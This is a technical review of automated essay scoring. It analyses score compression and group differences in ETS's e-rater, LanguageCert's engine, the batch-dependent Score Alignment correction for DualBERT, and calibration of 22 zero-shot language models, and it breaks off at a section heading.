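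Testers could detect the fault by calculating the ratio of spreads, the slope and the average error at each score level from the same data. The ratio is no use once a developer has scaled the marks, as ETS did, because scaling makes it 1 however badly the engine ranks the essays. The slope and the errors are still useful, but testers should compare them with a second human's figures, since human raters' marks also regress toward the mean.

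The limits can also miss problems other than compression. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which an engine had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. PRMSE measures how well the engine predicts true scores.

### Group differences on the GRE

ETS evaluated e-rater for the GRE on more than 750,000 essays written between September 2006 and September 2007, each with two human marks. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater easily met the overall limits. The SMD averaged 0.01 for issue essays and 0.02 for argument essays. On issue essays, e-rater's correlation with a human rater was 0.06 higher than the correlation between two humans.

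Results for individual questions were worse. With one set of weights and one intercept for all questions, e-rater exceeded the SMD limit of 0.15 on 37 of the 139 argument questions. ETS still preferred this generic version because it was easier to run and maintain.

The gap between e-rater's marks and human marks also stood out for two groups. E-rater marked issue essays by test takers in China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did, and argument essays by African American test takers as much as 0.18 standard deviations lower.

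*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) examined differences between e-rater and human scores by gender, ethnicity and country. According to Wendler and Bridgeman's summary of the research, e-rater and human raters gave most groups almost identical average marks, but e-rater gave much higher marks than human raters to essays from mainland China. This was puzzling because essays from other Asian countries showed no such gap, even those from Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland.

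Compression is far too small to explain the gap for China. When human and machine scores have equal spreads and a correlation of about 0.8, compression raises a group's machine average above its human average by 0.2 standard deviations for every standard deviation that the human average lies below the mean. To gain 0.60, test takers in China would have had to average three standard deviations below the mean.

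Another ETS study in the collection suggests other explanations, namely that e-rater is less severe than human raters on grammatical errors, tends to overvalue long essays and occasionally undervalues content. The design of the 2006 version makes this plausible. Its most heavily weighted features were generally organization, which checks for the parts of a conventional five-paragraph essay, and development, which measures the average length of those parts. A long essay with a standard structure could therefore score well despite many errors.

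Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, also suggest that human raters followed conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater might, for instance, refuse a high mark to any essay that misses the point of the question, while a weighted sum lets good structure make up for it. These are hypotheses, and they leave open whether e-rater, the raters or both are at fault.

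### Using e-rater as a check

Because of these group differences, ETS kept e-rater's marks out of GRE scores. From 2008 a human rater marked each essay, and e-rater marked it as a check. If the two marks were within half a point, the human mark stood. Otherwise a second human marked the essay, and ETS averaged the two human marks. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human reading, whereas every essay had at least two under the earlier system. Ramineni and Williamson conclude that the check prevented the group differences from harming test takers' scores.

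The choice cost a little accuracy. An earlier ETS analysis used 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice, and compared several ways of marking one test with the all-human score on the other:

| Marking of each essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One human, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two humans | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One human averaged with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

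Averaging the human mark with e-rater's gave the most consistent scores, but it would have carried half of any group difference into the final score, or up to 0.30 standard deviations for issue essays from China. ETS accepted scores about two percentage points less consistent to avoid this.

Compression has a different effect when the machine's mark is used only to check a human rater's. Suppose the example scorer does the checking, with its marks stretched to the human spread. If the marks follow a bell curve, about 60% of the essays that the first rater marked 6 would need a second reading, compared with about 40% of those marked 3. The machine cannot lower a 6 itself, but the second rater will often give a lower mark. Some of the 6s came from a generous first reading, so the extra readings can make the final marks more accurate.

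### ETS's practice in 2025–2026

ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* says that GRE essays still receive an e-rater score but does not explain how it affects the final mark. TOEFL has moved further from human marking. TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation site, says that a human and a machine used to both score every response. It quotes an ETS document stating that AI now "manages most of the scoring" while human raters review a sample.

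A human mark on every essay, which protected GRE test takers, is therefore no longer standard for TOEFL. This makes the evaluation of the engine more important, and limits designed for a machine that complements human raters are a weak safeguard when the machine marks alone. ETS may well apply stricter tests to the engine. *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice* (Rotou and Rupp, 2020) describes an evaluation at ETS that considers the purpose of the scoring, the design of the test and the quality of the human marks. But ETS's guide for teachers gives no figures for the new engine's agreement with humans, the spread of its marks or its errors at each level.

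The guide does describe a step that could hide or undo compression. ETS converts total writing points to the reported scale by equipercentile linking, which matches scores with the same percentile rank on different versions of a test. If the reference scores are widely spread, the reported scores will be too, even if the engine's marks are bunched. But the conversion would not correct errors in the order of the essays, and the guide does not say whether humans or a machine marked the reference essays.

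### LanguageCert's validation report

A more recent engine shows the pattern that ETS's scaling was meant to remove. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) compares machine and human marks for 2,394 people who took an academic English test with two writing tasks, each marked out of 32 points. LanguageCert runs the test, developed the engine and published the report, so this is a vendor's account of its own product, as are the ETS studies of e-rater. The engine uses regression to predict the human marks from counted features and the output of a fine-tuned BERT network.

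| | Task 1, human | Task 1, machine | Task 2, human | Task 2, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 18.10 | 17.65 | 18.03 | 17.66 |
| Standard deviation | 6.24 | 5.37 | 6.17 | 5.35 |
| Lowest mark | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Highest mark | 32 | 28 | 32 | 27 |

The SMD is about −0.07 on task 1 and −0.06 on task 2, well within the 0.15 limit. The rank correlation is 0.87 on both tasks. If the ordinary correlation is similar, QWK would be about 0.86, so the engine would also easily meet the 0.70 minimum.

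But the spread of the machine's marks is only 0.86 of the human spread on task 1 and 0.87 on task 2. This is almost exactly the ratio expected from least squares at a correlation of 0.87, and it implies a slope of about 0.75 for machine marks against human marks. The compression also shows in the extreme marks. Among responses with full marks from humans, the machine marked at least one on task 1 four or more points lower, and at least one on task 2 five or more points lower. It gave at least 4 points to the task 1 response that humans gave 1.

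Coniam and colleagues do not report the average error at each score level, so the number of strong and weak writers affected is unknown. They set targets for correlation, for fit to a statistical model of the marking and for the rate of large discrepancies, but none for the spread of scores. They also say the engine's range of scores is comparable to that of an experienced human marker, which is hard to reconcile with a top mark of 28 or 27 out of 32.

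Only about 1.5% of responses had a gap between machine and human marks big enough to trigger a review, compared with roughly 10% when two humans mark the same work. According to the report, this comparison favours the machine because its marks were checked against final human scores that LanguageCert had already moderated. LanguageCert plans to compare the engine with several independent raters and test for group differences in later studies.

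Applying ETS's 2006 scaling to task 1 would multiply each machine mark's distance from the machine's average by 1.16 and raise the top mark from 28 to about 30. Coniam and colleagues do not describe such a step.

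## Score Alignment: a linear correction for a fine-tuned scorer

In a July 2026 *IEEE Access* paper, Choi and colleagues presented Score Alignment, a stretching step of a kind that LanguageCert's report does not describe. After a scorer has been fine-tuned, the step moves the two ends of its score range and rescales the scores in between linearly. In their tests, it brought the scorer slightly closer to human raters when training essays were plentiful, and a good deal closer when they were scarce. As published, though, it makes a student's mark depend on the other essays in the same batch.

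### DualBERT and the bias it is meant to have

The scorer, DualBERT, processes each essay with two BERT networks. The smaller one encodes each sentence separately, and a further layer relates up to 60 sentences to each other to capture features of the whole essay, such as organization. The larger one processes the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) as continuous text to capture local features, such as grammatical errors. DualBERT combines the two outputs to predict an overall mark and marks for traits such as content, word choice and sentence fluency. Training follows the procedure described earlier, so every prediction lies between 0 and 1.

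The gains from Score Alignment imply a larger bias than the one in Choi and colleagues' illustration, where a true mark of 1 gets a prediction of 0.95 to 0.99 and a true mark of 0 gets 0.01 to 0.05. If the real errors were that small, rounding would correct nearly all of them on most scales, and Score Alignment would have almost nothing left to improve.

### Moving the end points

In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues train the network on three-fifths of the human-marked essays for each prompt (essay question), use another fifth as a development set and keep the last fifth for testing. They use the development set first to choose the best version of the network and then to estimate the correction. Because they choose the version that does best on these essays, its errors on them are probably a little smaller than on new essays, which would make the correction slightly too weak.

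The correction starts from two gaps. The top gap is the average of the highest 5% of human marks in the development set minus the average of the highest 5% of predictions. The bottom gap is the same difference for the lowest 5%. The next step turns to the essays that need marks, finds the lowest and highest predictions among them, and adds the gaps to get new end points:

a = lowest prediction + bottom gap

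b = highest prediction + top gap

If either result lies outside the range from 0 to 1, the formula replaces it with the nearer limit, which is called clipping. It then rescales all the predictions so that they run from a to b:

aligned prediction = a + (prediction − lowest) / (highest − lowest) × (b − a)

Suppose the predictions for a batch of new essays run from 0.10 to 0.88. In the development set, the lowest human marks average 0.00 and the lowest predictions 0.08, so the bottom gap is −0.08. The highest human marks average 1.00 and the highest predictions 0.90, so the top gap is 0.10. The new end points are therefore

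a = 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02

b = 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.98

The correction stretches the predictions by a factor of 0.96/0.78, or 1.23. A prediction of 0.84 becomes 0.02 + (0.74/0.78) × 0.96 = 0.93. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original prediction converts to 5.2 and rounds to 5, while the aligned one converts to 5.65 and rounds to 6.

Score Alignment compares the ends of two distributions, so its aim is to give the machine marks the human range, not to bring the slope to 1. The essays with the top 5% of human marks may not be the same essays as those with the top 5% of machine marks. In the earlier example, human marks have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and machine marks correlate with them at 0.8. The top 5% of human marks average 5.06 and the top 5% of machine marks average 4.65, a gap of 0.41. But the essays with the top 5% of human marks get an average machine mark of only 4.32, which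 is 0.74 too low. Closing the smaller gap is a sensible aim, since a slope of 1 against a single rater's marks would overcorrect.

### A mark that depends on the batch

Now suppose one more essay joins the batch, with a prediction of 0.95. The highest prediction rises from 0.88 to 0.95, so b would be 1.05, and clipping reduces it to 1. The essay predicted at 0.84 now gets

0.02 + (0.74/0.85) × 0.98 = 0.87

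which converts to 5.4 and rounds to 5. Neither its text nor the network has changed. Its writer has lost a point because somebody else wrote a better essay.

Clipping causes most of this drop. If b had stayed at 1.05, the essay would have scored 0.92 and remained a 6. Clipping an end point flattens the whole line, including the part far from the limit.

Small batches can distort scores even without clipping. In a class whose predictions run only from 0.40 to 0.62, the formula adds the full top gap to the highest prediction, although that gap came from essays near the top of the scale. That essay moves from 0.62 to 0.72 and gets a 5. In the original batch, an essay with a prediction of 0.65 would move to 0.70 and get a 4. Score Alignment preserves the order of essays within a batch, but across batches it can give a lower mark to an essay that the network rated higher.

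The correction also tends to weaken as the batch grows, because larger batches usually contain more extreme predictions, which makes the fixed gaps smaller relative to the range. If the outputs follow a bell curve, as in the example with a correlation of 0.8, and ignoring the limits of the scale, the typical stretch would be about 1.26 for a class of 25, 1.18 for a batch of 350 and 1.13 for a batch of 10,000. Matching the human spread would take a stretch of 1.25.

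This dependence on the batch is a serious fault in a high-stakes test. Students expect a mark to reflect their own essay and the rubric. An uncorrected network gives the same text the same mark every time, but with Score Alignment, an examiner re-marking one essay after an appeal would have to reassemble the original batch. The formula can't mark an essay on its own, because it divides by the difference between the highest and lowest predictions, which would be zero.

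Choi and colleagues list the need to score the whole test set first as a limitation. They treat it as a practical problem and suggest that a large collection of unmarked essays from other sources could solve it. That would work if the collection supplied fixed values for the lowest and highest predictions, because the same linear correction would then apply to every student.

A simpler remedy is to take the line from the development set alone. In the example, it would send a prediction of 0.08 to 0 and a prediction of 0.90 to 1:

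aligned prediction = (prediction − 0.08) / 0.82

An essay at 0.84 then always gets 0.93, and an essay at 0.95 gets 1.06, which the scorer can cap at 1 without changing any other essay's score. E-rater already scaled scores this way, using a mean and standard deviation fixed in advance. Rangel and Davalos likewise estimate their cut-point correction for zero-shot scorers from a calibration set only.

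The drawback of fixed end points is that a line set from old essays will not adapt if the network scores a new group of essays too close to the middle, perhaps because the prompt is unfamiliar. Choi and colleagues intend Score Alignment to deal with differences between the training and test essays, which is a reason to look at the new batch. But the lowest and highest predictions can't show whether a batch has a narrow range because the network compresses the scores or because the essays are similar in quality. A developer who suspects compression needs human marks for some of the new essays.

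### Results on three collections of essays

The main test used ASAP++, a public collection of 12,978 essays by students in grades 7 to 10, with eight prompts and eleven kinds of mark (the overall mark and the traits). Choi and colleagues trained a separate network for each prompt, using about 1,000 essays for all but the smallest prompt, and repeated the experiment with five random splits of the data. They also ran a second version, which they call the 32-data setting, with only 32 essays for training and another 32 for development, so it requires 64 rated essays.

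They also tested the correction on two collections of essays by learners of English. ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays with marks from 1 to 5 for seven qualities, and TOEFL11 has 12,100 essays in three score bands. For these, one network covered all the prompts, and the results are averages over ten splits into training and development essays.

| Essays | Training data | QWK before | QWK after |
|---|---|---|---|
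| ASAP++ | Full | 0.701 | 0.712 |
| ASAP++ | 32 essays | 0.593 | 0.630 |
| ELLIPSE | Full | 0.639 | 0.661 |
| ELLIPSE | 32 essays | 0.484 | 0.521 |
| TOEFL11 | Full | 0.725 | 0.726 |
| TOEFL11 | 32 essays | 0.514 | 0.558 |

The ASAP++ figures in the table are averages over the eleven kinds of mark. With full data the gain is 0.011, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.019. Averaging by prompt instead gives a gain of 0.008, from 0.720 to 0.728. The improvement is probably real for these essays, but it is small. The interval reflects only five splits of the same collection, so it is weak evidence of how the method would do on a new prompt.

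In the full-data test, results improved on average for every kind of mark, from 0.763 to 0.772 for the overall mark and from 0.578 to 0.613 for "voice", but hardly at all for language. The gains average 0.013 on the four prompts with longer scales and 0.003 on the four that use marks from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. This may be because rounding to a short scale widens the spread of the marks and leaves less to correct. With 32 training essays, however, the short scales gain most, so the length of the scale can't be the whole explanation.

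Score Alignment may have helped so little on TOEFL11 with full data because the cut-points already counter compression. Choi and colleagues convert each prediction to a scale from 1 to 5 and place the band limits at 2.25 and 3.75. If the three bands sit at 1, 3 and 5 on that scale, rounding to the nearest band would place the limits at 2 and 4. The narrower middle band puts more essays in the outer bands, much as stretching the predictions would.

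Two other techniques in the paper were less effective when training essays were scarce. One adds a second round of training that tries different weights for the traits, and on its own it raised the ASAP++ average only from 0.593 to 0.595. The other uses the network to mark unrated essays and then trains a new network on the most confident marks, which gave 0.604. All three together reached 0.639, and Score Alignment alone achieved most of that improvement. It also requires no extra training, but it needs continuous predictions, which makes it hard to apply to models that write their marks as text.

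Choi and colleagues also tried percentages other than 5% for the two ends, and QWK barely changed. In the 32-essay setting on ASAP++, it was 0.626 with 2.5%, where a single prediction sets each end, 0.630 with either 5% or 10%, and 0.628 with 20%.

Part of this stability comes from the design. The 32 development essays are balanced across marks, so on a scale from 0 to 3 about eight of them have the top mark. The highest human marks therefore average 1 whether the share is 2.5% or 20%, and only the average prediction changes. The check does not cover the full-data setting or individual essays, whose marks could change while the average QWK stays the same.

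### Why the gain shrinks with more training data

A network trained on few essays is poor at distinguishing strong writing from weak, so its marks are more compressed. Training on more essays raises the correlation with human marks and leaves less compression to correct.

Under the formulas for QWK, matching the human spread raises the QWK of a scorer with the smallest possible squared error from 2r²/(1 + r²) to r, where r is the correlation between its scores and the human scores. The gain is 0.056 at a correlation of 0.65, 0.035 at 0.73 and only 0.005 at 0.9.

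The first two correlations are roughly those this rule implies for DualBERT on ASAP++ with 32 essays and with full data. Its actual gains, 0.037 and 0.011, are smaller than the rule predicts. The network's scores may have been less compressed than the rule assumes, partly because Choi and colleagues chose the version with the best QWK on the development set, and QWK favours a wider spread than squared error does. Rounding also widens the spread. Score Alignment may also have fallen short of the human spread, as it tends to in larger batches.

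Later experiments combined all three techniques with an average of four models. This raised QWK from 0.494 to 0.627 with 16 training essays, and from 0.675 to 0.718 with 128. Score Alignment contributed most at every size. Because the combined gain was smaller with more essays, developers with a thousand marked essays should expect Score Alignment to improve QWK only slightly, though even a small change in QWK can matter to the few students at the ends of the scale.

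### How compressed was DualBERT?

Choi and colleagues do not report the spread of DualBERT's marks, but their results allow an estimate. Uto splits QWK into two factors. When the human and machine averages are equal,

QWK ≈ r × 2s / (1 + s²)

where s is the spread of the machine marks divided by the spread of the human marks. A linear stretch changes s and leaves r alone, apart from the effects of rounding and clipping. If Score Alignment made the two spreads equal, the QWK afterwards is simply r, and dividing the QWK before by the QWK after gives the second factor. For ASAP++ with full data this is 0.701/0.712, or 0.985, which corresponds to a spread ratio of 0.84. Multiplying that ratio by r gives the slope.

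| Essays | Implied spread ratio before correction | Implied slope before correction |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP++, full data | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| ASAP++, 32 essays | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| ELLIPSE, full data | 0.77 | 0.51 |

These figures are rough. Given the confidence interval for the gain on ASAP++, the first ratio could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.91. The marks were less compressed than the table suggests if some of the gain came from correcting an offset, and more compressed if the corrected marks were still less spread out than the human ones. The QWK values are also averages over many traits and prompts, each with its own spread.

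Still, the estimates are plausible because they lie between the measured ratios for LanguageCert's engine (about 0.87) and the median zero-shot model (0.62). They also imply far more compression than the illustration of 0.95 to 0.99. If the human mean is in the middle of the scale, then with a slope of 0.60, essays with a true mark of 1 get an average prediction of about 0.80.

### What QWK leaves out

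Choi and colleagues report only QWK as a measure of accuracy. They don't give the average error at each human mark, so a reader can't tell whether the method reduced the error for essays at the top and bottom, as intended. They also don't give the mean absolute error (the average distance between machine and human marks), which matters because stretching can raise QWK while making marks less accurate on average, as it did in the earlier example. They report no results for groups of students.

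Breaking results down by level can reveal differences that no single agreement figure would show. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, a general language model tested on TOEFL11 put 84.9% of medium essays in the right band but only 57.6% of low ones.

Professional testing standards in the US have a similar requirement. According to *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), Standard 2.14 requires testers to report standard errors of measurement at several score levels, unless they have evidence that the error is constant. Standard 2.15 extends this to groups of test takers whose errors are likely to differ. Both standards concern the precision of marks, so a full check for compression would also include the average signed error at each score level.

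Choi and colleagues compare their best averages, 0.714 by trait and 0.732 by prompt, with a QWK of 0.754 between two human raters, and conclude that the model agrees with humans almost as closely as humans agree with each other. The comparison is loose because the human figure is for overall marks, on which DualBERT with Score Alignment reached 0.772, while the averages include traits that are harder to score. The human figure is also too low a benchmark when the final mark is the average of two raters' marks. Uto's formulas imply that a scorer as accurate as one human rater would reach about 0.81 against that average if the two raters agree at 0.754.

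### Evidence from other fine-tuned scorers

Published studies of fine-tuned scorers rarely measure compression directly. In *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, Ormerod and Kehat (2025) trained six networks on 17,307 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection than ASAP++, and tested them on 7,421 others. QWK ranged from 0.784 to 0.798, compared with 0.745 between human raters. Ormerod and Kehat don't report the spread of the machine marks or a confusion matrix, which would show how many essays with each human mark received each machine mark.

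Their figures put rough limits on the slope. When the averages are equal, the slope is QWK × (1 + s²)/2, where s is the standard deviation of the networks' marks divided by that of the human marks. If the two sets of marks were equally spread, the networks' slopes would be 0.78 to 0.80. If the networks had the smallest squared error possible given their correlation with the human marks, the slopes would be 0.64 to 0.66. A second human rater whose marks were as spread out as the first's would have a slope of about 0.75, between these two ranges. So the networks may compress marks more or less than a human rater does, and we would need only the standard deviation of their marks to tell which.

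Hua, Jiao and Wang (2025), in *Exploration of Summarization by Generative Language Models to Enhance Automated Scoring*, used training essays from the same collection and had GPT-5 shorten the long ones before a network scored them. Their best system reached a QWK of 0.888. They warn that the marks are unbalanced, with 5.6% of essays at 5 and 0.9% at 6, but they also evaluate their systems with QWK alone. Errors on so few essays barely change QWK. On the thousand ASAP 2.0 essays that Rangel and Davalos drew, a scorer that gave all ten 6s a 5 and got every other mark right would have a QWK of 0.995.

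The best system also tuned its cut-points by computer search. Such a search can widen the spread of marks if that raises agreement, so part of the system's high QWK may come from an unmeasured correction for compression.

Reporting more of the usual measures would not fill the gap. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (Ormerod, 2025) follows the ETS acceptance framework and evaluates a fine-tuned scorer by QWK, exact agreement and SMD, including SMD for groups of students. None of these measures isolates the spread of the scores. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) reports root mean squared errors on ELLIPSE of 0.44 points for BERT and 0.42 for DeBERTa, a later network of the same type, but these figures combine errors from all levels of the scale.

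Average marks for groups offer some indirect evidence. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* compares human and machine averages on ASAP 2.0 for 14 overlapping groups of students. Students with an identified disability had the lowest human average, 2.36, and their machine average was 0.20 higher. Asian and Pacific Islander students had the highest human average, 3.32, and their machine average was only 0.07 higher. Across the groups, the machine average rises by about 0.88 for each one-point rise in the human average.

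That is probably milder than the compression of individual marks. The scorer's QWK was 0.727, which suggests a slope between about 0.57 and 0.73 for single essays, by the same reasoning as for Ormerod and Kehat's networks. Raters' errors on single essays mostly cancel in a group average, so a slope based on groups excludes the compression that rater error causes.

The study attributes the raised averages to regression to the mean. This can explain why the lowest group gained most, but not why every group gained, including those already above the overall average. A more likely cause of the general rise is the extra weight the study gave to errors on rare marks. This weighting in effect treats all six marks as equally common, which would make their average 3.5, but the real average is close to 3. A straight line can remove an upward shift like this along with the compression, provided the developer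 fits the line to essays with the usual mix of marks.

Some developers add examples of rare marks before training instead of correcting predictions. Gunduz, Gierl and Bulut (2025), in *Enhancing Essay Scoring with GPT-2 Using Back Translation Techniques*, translated essays into Turkish and back into English to create paraphrases, and doubled the number of essays at marks with fewer than 50 examples. On prompt 8 of the original ASAP collection, which has the fewest essays, QWK rose by 33%. They had first reduced that prompt's scale from 0–60 to six categories, so the result is not comparable with Choi and colleagues' figures. QWK also does not measure how much of the improvement came from the ends of the scale.

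Severe compression is easy to see in a plot of a scorer's results. *IELTS Writing Revision Platform with Automated Essay Scoring and Adaptive Feedback* (2025) plots predictions from one version of a scorer for IELTS, an English test with bands up to 9. The human bands ran from 5.0 to 9.0, but the predictions clustered tightly around 6.0 to 6.5, and the scorer tended to rate essays in bands 7.5 to 9.0 too low. The developers took the plots as a reason to revise the model.

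## Twenty-two language models: right order, wrong scale

Studies of fine-tuned scorers rarely break errors down by mark, but Rangel and Davalos do so for zero-shot scorers. In November 2026 they reported how 22 general language models marked the same collection of school essays, and how far a small set of human-marked essays could correct the results. They conclude that the models understand essays well enough but place them badly on the human scale. Their figures support the claim about scale better than the claim about understanding.

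### The essays and the models

The essays come from ASAP 2.0, a corpus of about 25,000 argumentative essays that US secondary students wrote in response to source texts. *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a successor to the original ASAP collection, adding the consistent rubrics and student background data that the original lacked. The corpus originated in a scoring competition that ended in July 2024, according to The Learning Agency's *Datasets*. Only 156 of the 17,307 essays in the public training set scored a 6, based on the counts in *RubricWorld* (2026).

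Rangel and Davalos drew their 1,000 essays at random from these, so only ten had a score of 6. Including the other 146 essays with that score would have given a much firmer estimate of how the models score the best writers.

Eighteen of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Rangel and Davalos focused on these because data rules often prevent schools from sending students' work to outside companies. The models range from 21 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

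The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached a QWK of 0.604, so none met the 0.70 that ETS's acceptance rules require. The median was 0.481. Model size was a poor predictor of QWK. Gemma-4-31B reached 0.578 with 31 billion parameters, compared with 744 billion for GLM-5.2, while the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached only 0.472. At list prices, marking 1,000 essays would cost $0.29 with Gemma-4-31B and $1.83 with GLM-5.2.

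The other four are Anthropic's proprietary Claude models, which marked only the first 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest QWK, 0.748, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.734. On those 50 essays, the 95% confidence interval is 0.59 to 0.85 for Fable 5.1 and 0.38 to 0.75 for GLM-5.2. Fable 5.1 may well be the better scorer, but 50 essays are too few to be sure. They are also too few to test for compression, since a typical 50 would include only three or four that humans marked 5 or 6. Rangel and Davalos report only QWK for the Claude models, so their evidence of compression comes from the 18 open-weight models.

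### How the open-weight models used the scale

Nearly all the marks these 18 models gave were between 2 and 4, so their average rose only from 2.15 for essays that humans marked 1 to 4.00 for essays that humans marked 6, a slope of 0.37. The median model matched the human mark on just 3% of the 72 essays marked 5 or 6, and on 8% of the 79 marked 1.

All the models compressed their marks, but their offsets differed in direction, from −0.49 for gpt-oss-20b to +0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some researchers have called language models harsh markers and others have called them lenient. Rangel and Davalos suggest that the researchers disagree because they tested different models.

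The wording of the prompt also matters, and Rangel and Davalos tried only one prompt. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, ran an older open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, on all 24,728 essays in ASAP 2.0. When the prompt described only the six-point scale, the model's marks had 0.71 times the spread of the human marks, and QWK was 0.533. With the full rubric, the spread ratio rose to 0.90 and QWK to 0.601. Rangel and Davalos's median spread ratio of 0.62 may therefore not hold for zero-shot scoring with other models or prompts.

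Poor ranking remains a larger problem than compression. By Uto's formula, stretching the median model's marks to match the spread of human marks would raise its QWK only from about 0.47 to 0.53.

### Comparison with a second human

A second human rater's marks would also fall back towards the mean, so noise in the human marks must explain some of the gap at the ends of the scale. A rough estimate of its share needs only the average human mark, 2.94, and the published agreement between two human raters, a QWK of 0.745, which can stand in for their correlation. A second rater would then average

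2.94 + 0.745 × (6 − 2.94) = 5.2 on essays marked 6

2.94 + 0.745 × (1 − 2.94) = 1.5 on essays marked 1

On average, the models scored the 6s 2.0 points too low, and about 0.8 points of that gap would also appear with a second human. They scored the 1s 1.15 points too high on average, and about 0.5 points of that gap would also appear with a second human. More than half of each gap is therefore due to the models.

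The figure of 0.745 is doubtful for two reasons, which would shift the estimate in opposite directions. First, Ormerod attributes it to PERSUADE, the earlier collection on which ASAP 2.0 builds, where 3.4% of essays have a 6 and the marks are more spread out. If raters make errors of the same size on both collections, their agreement on these 1,000 essays would be nearer 0.70, and a second rater would average 5.1 on the 6s. Second, each published mark may combine two raters' judgments. If so, some of their errors have already cancelled, and the average would be about 5.6. Both averages are more than a point above the models' 4.00.

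In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) separated rater noise from compression using four essay questions from the original ASAP collection, in which two raters marked every essay. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's mark and compared the models' marks with those of the second rater, whose errors are independent of the grouping. All 11 models still compressed their marks on two of the questions. There was no compression on another, and the pattern reversed on the last, which asked for long narratives. Compression in language models is therefore real but depends on the task, and results from ASAP 2.0 may not carry over to other kinds of writing.

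### Fitting the marks to the human scale

Rangel and Davalos correct the marks in two steps, both based on a calibration set of human-marked essays. The first is a linear regression that predicts the human mark from the average mark of the three best models and the logarithm of the essay's length. In one run with 100 calibration essays, the regression gave

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model mark) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

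The second step uses five cut-points to convert s to one of six marks. The cut-points are first set so that each mark goes to the same share of calibration essays as it did under the human raters. A search then moves them one at a time to raise QWK on the calibration set. In this run they ended at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03.

All three models gave one 610-word essay a 3, while the human mark was 5. The regression gives the essay an s of 3.68, which is between the third and fourth cut-points, so its corrected mark is 4, halfway between the models' mark and the human one. Unlike Score Alignment, this correction would give the essay the same mark in any batch.

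Rangel and Davalos repeated the procedure on 40 random splits of the 1,000 essays for each size of calibration set. The average QWK on the remaining essays was:

| Information used | 25 marked essays | 100 marked essays | 400 marked essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Length | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Three models and length | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

With 25 marked essays, the full correction passes 0.70, and with 100 it slightly exceeds the human figure of 0.745. That is a good result for an afternoon or two of marking, but the networks that Ormerod and Kehat fine-tuned on 17,307 essays did better, at 0.784 to 0.798.

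QWK understates the gain at the ends of the scale. The next table uses 100 calibration essays. An essay is "found" if humans marked it 1 and the machine did too, or if humans marked it 5 or 6 and the machine gave it either of those marks.

| Method | QWK | 5s and 6s found | 1s found | Two or more points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncorrected | 0.575 | 9% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Best model, cut-points | 0.538 | 53% | 54% | 19.6% |
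| Three models, cut-points | 0.621 | 49% | 52% | 10.2% |
| Length, cut-points | 0.688 | 58% | 35% | 6.1% |
| Three models and length, cut-points | 0.758 | 71% | 45% | 3.2% |

(The uncorrected QWK is below 0.604 because each run chose its best model from the calibration essays alone, and so did not always choose GLM-5.2.)

Cut-points do little for a single model. Its marks are whole numbers, nearly all of them 2, 3 or 4, so a cut-point can only relabel all essays with the same mark, for example by turning every 4 into a 5. This change identifies about half the strong essays but nearly triples the number of large errors. Averaging three models gives a finer scale, and adding essay length makes it finer still.

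The full correction found 71% of the 5s and 6s, up from 9%, but it also gave extreme marks to many essays that did not deserve them. It gave a 1, 5 or 6 to 180 in every 1,000 essays. By the shares in the table, about 51 of those would be true 5s and 6s and 36 would be true 1s. The other 93, roughly half, received an extreme mark that the human raters had not given. The uncorrected model gave extreme marks to only about 30 essays in 1,000, but roughly 23 of those marks were correct. Most of the new errors must be small, since only 3.2% of all essays ended up two or more points off, but a 5 from the corrected scorer is weaker evidence of a strong essay than the 71% recovery rate implies.

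Counting 5s and 6s together also hides errors between the two scores, because a correction that gave every 6 a 5 would still count as finding the 6s. The cut-point between 5 and 6 is the hardest to set, since a calibration set of 100 essays contains one 6 on average and a set of 25 usually contains none.

### New essay questions

A school may not want to mark essays by hand for each new assignment, so Rangel and Davalos also tested the correction on each of the seven essay questions in turn after fitting it to the other six. QWK averaged 0.74 and reached at least 0.70 on five of the seven questions. Each fit used more than 700 marked essays, so the results do not show how well a correction based on 25 or 100 essays would transfer.

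On a question about car-free cities, the correction lowered the best model's QWK from 0.70 to 0.63. Essay length caused the drop. Essays on this question had a median of 436 words, compared with 340 for the whole sample, yet their average human mark was an ordinary 2.92. With the coefficients from the earlier run, the extra length would wrongly raise a typical essay's s by about 0.35 points. Length alone gave a QWK of only 0.49 on these essays, whereas the three models without length stayed at 0.70. Rangel and Davalos therefore advise fitting the length term separately for each question where marked essays are available.

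### How much of the correction is just length

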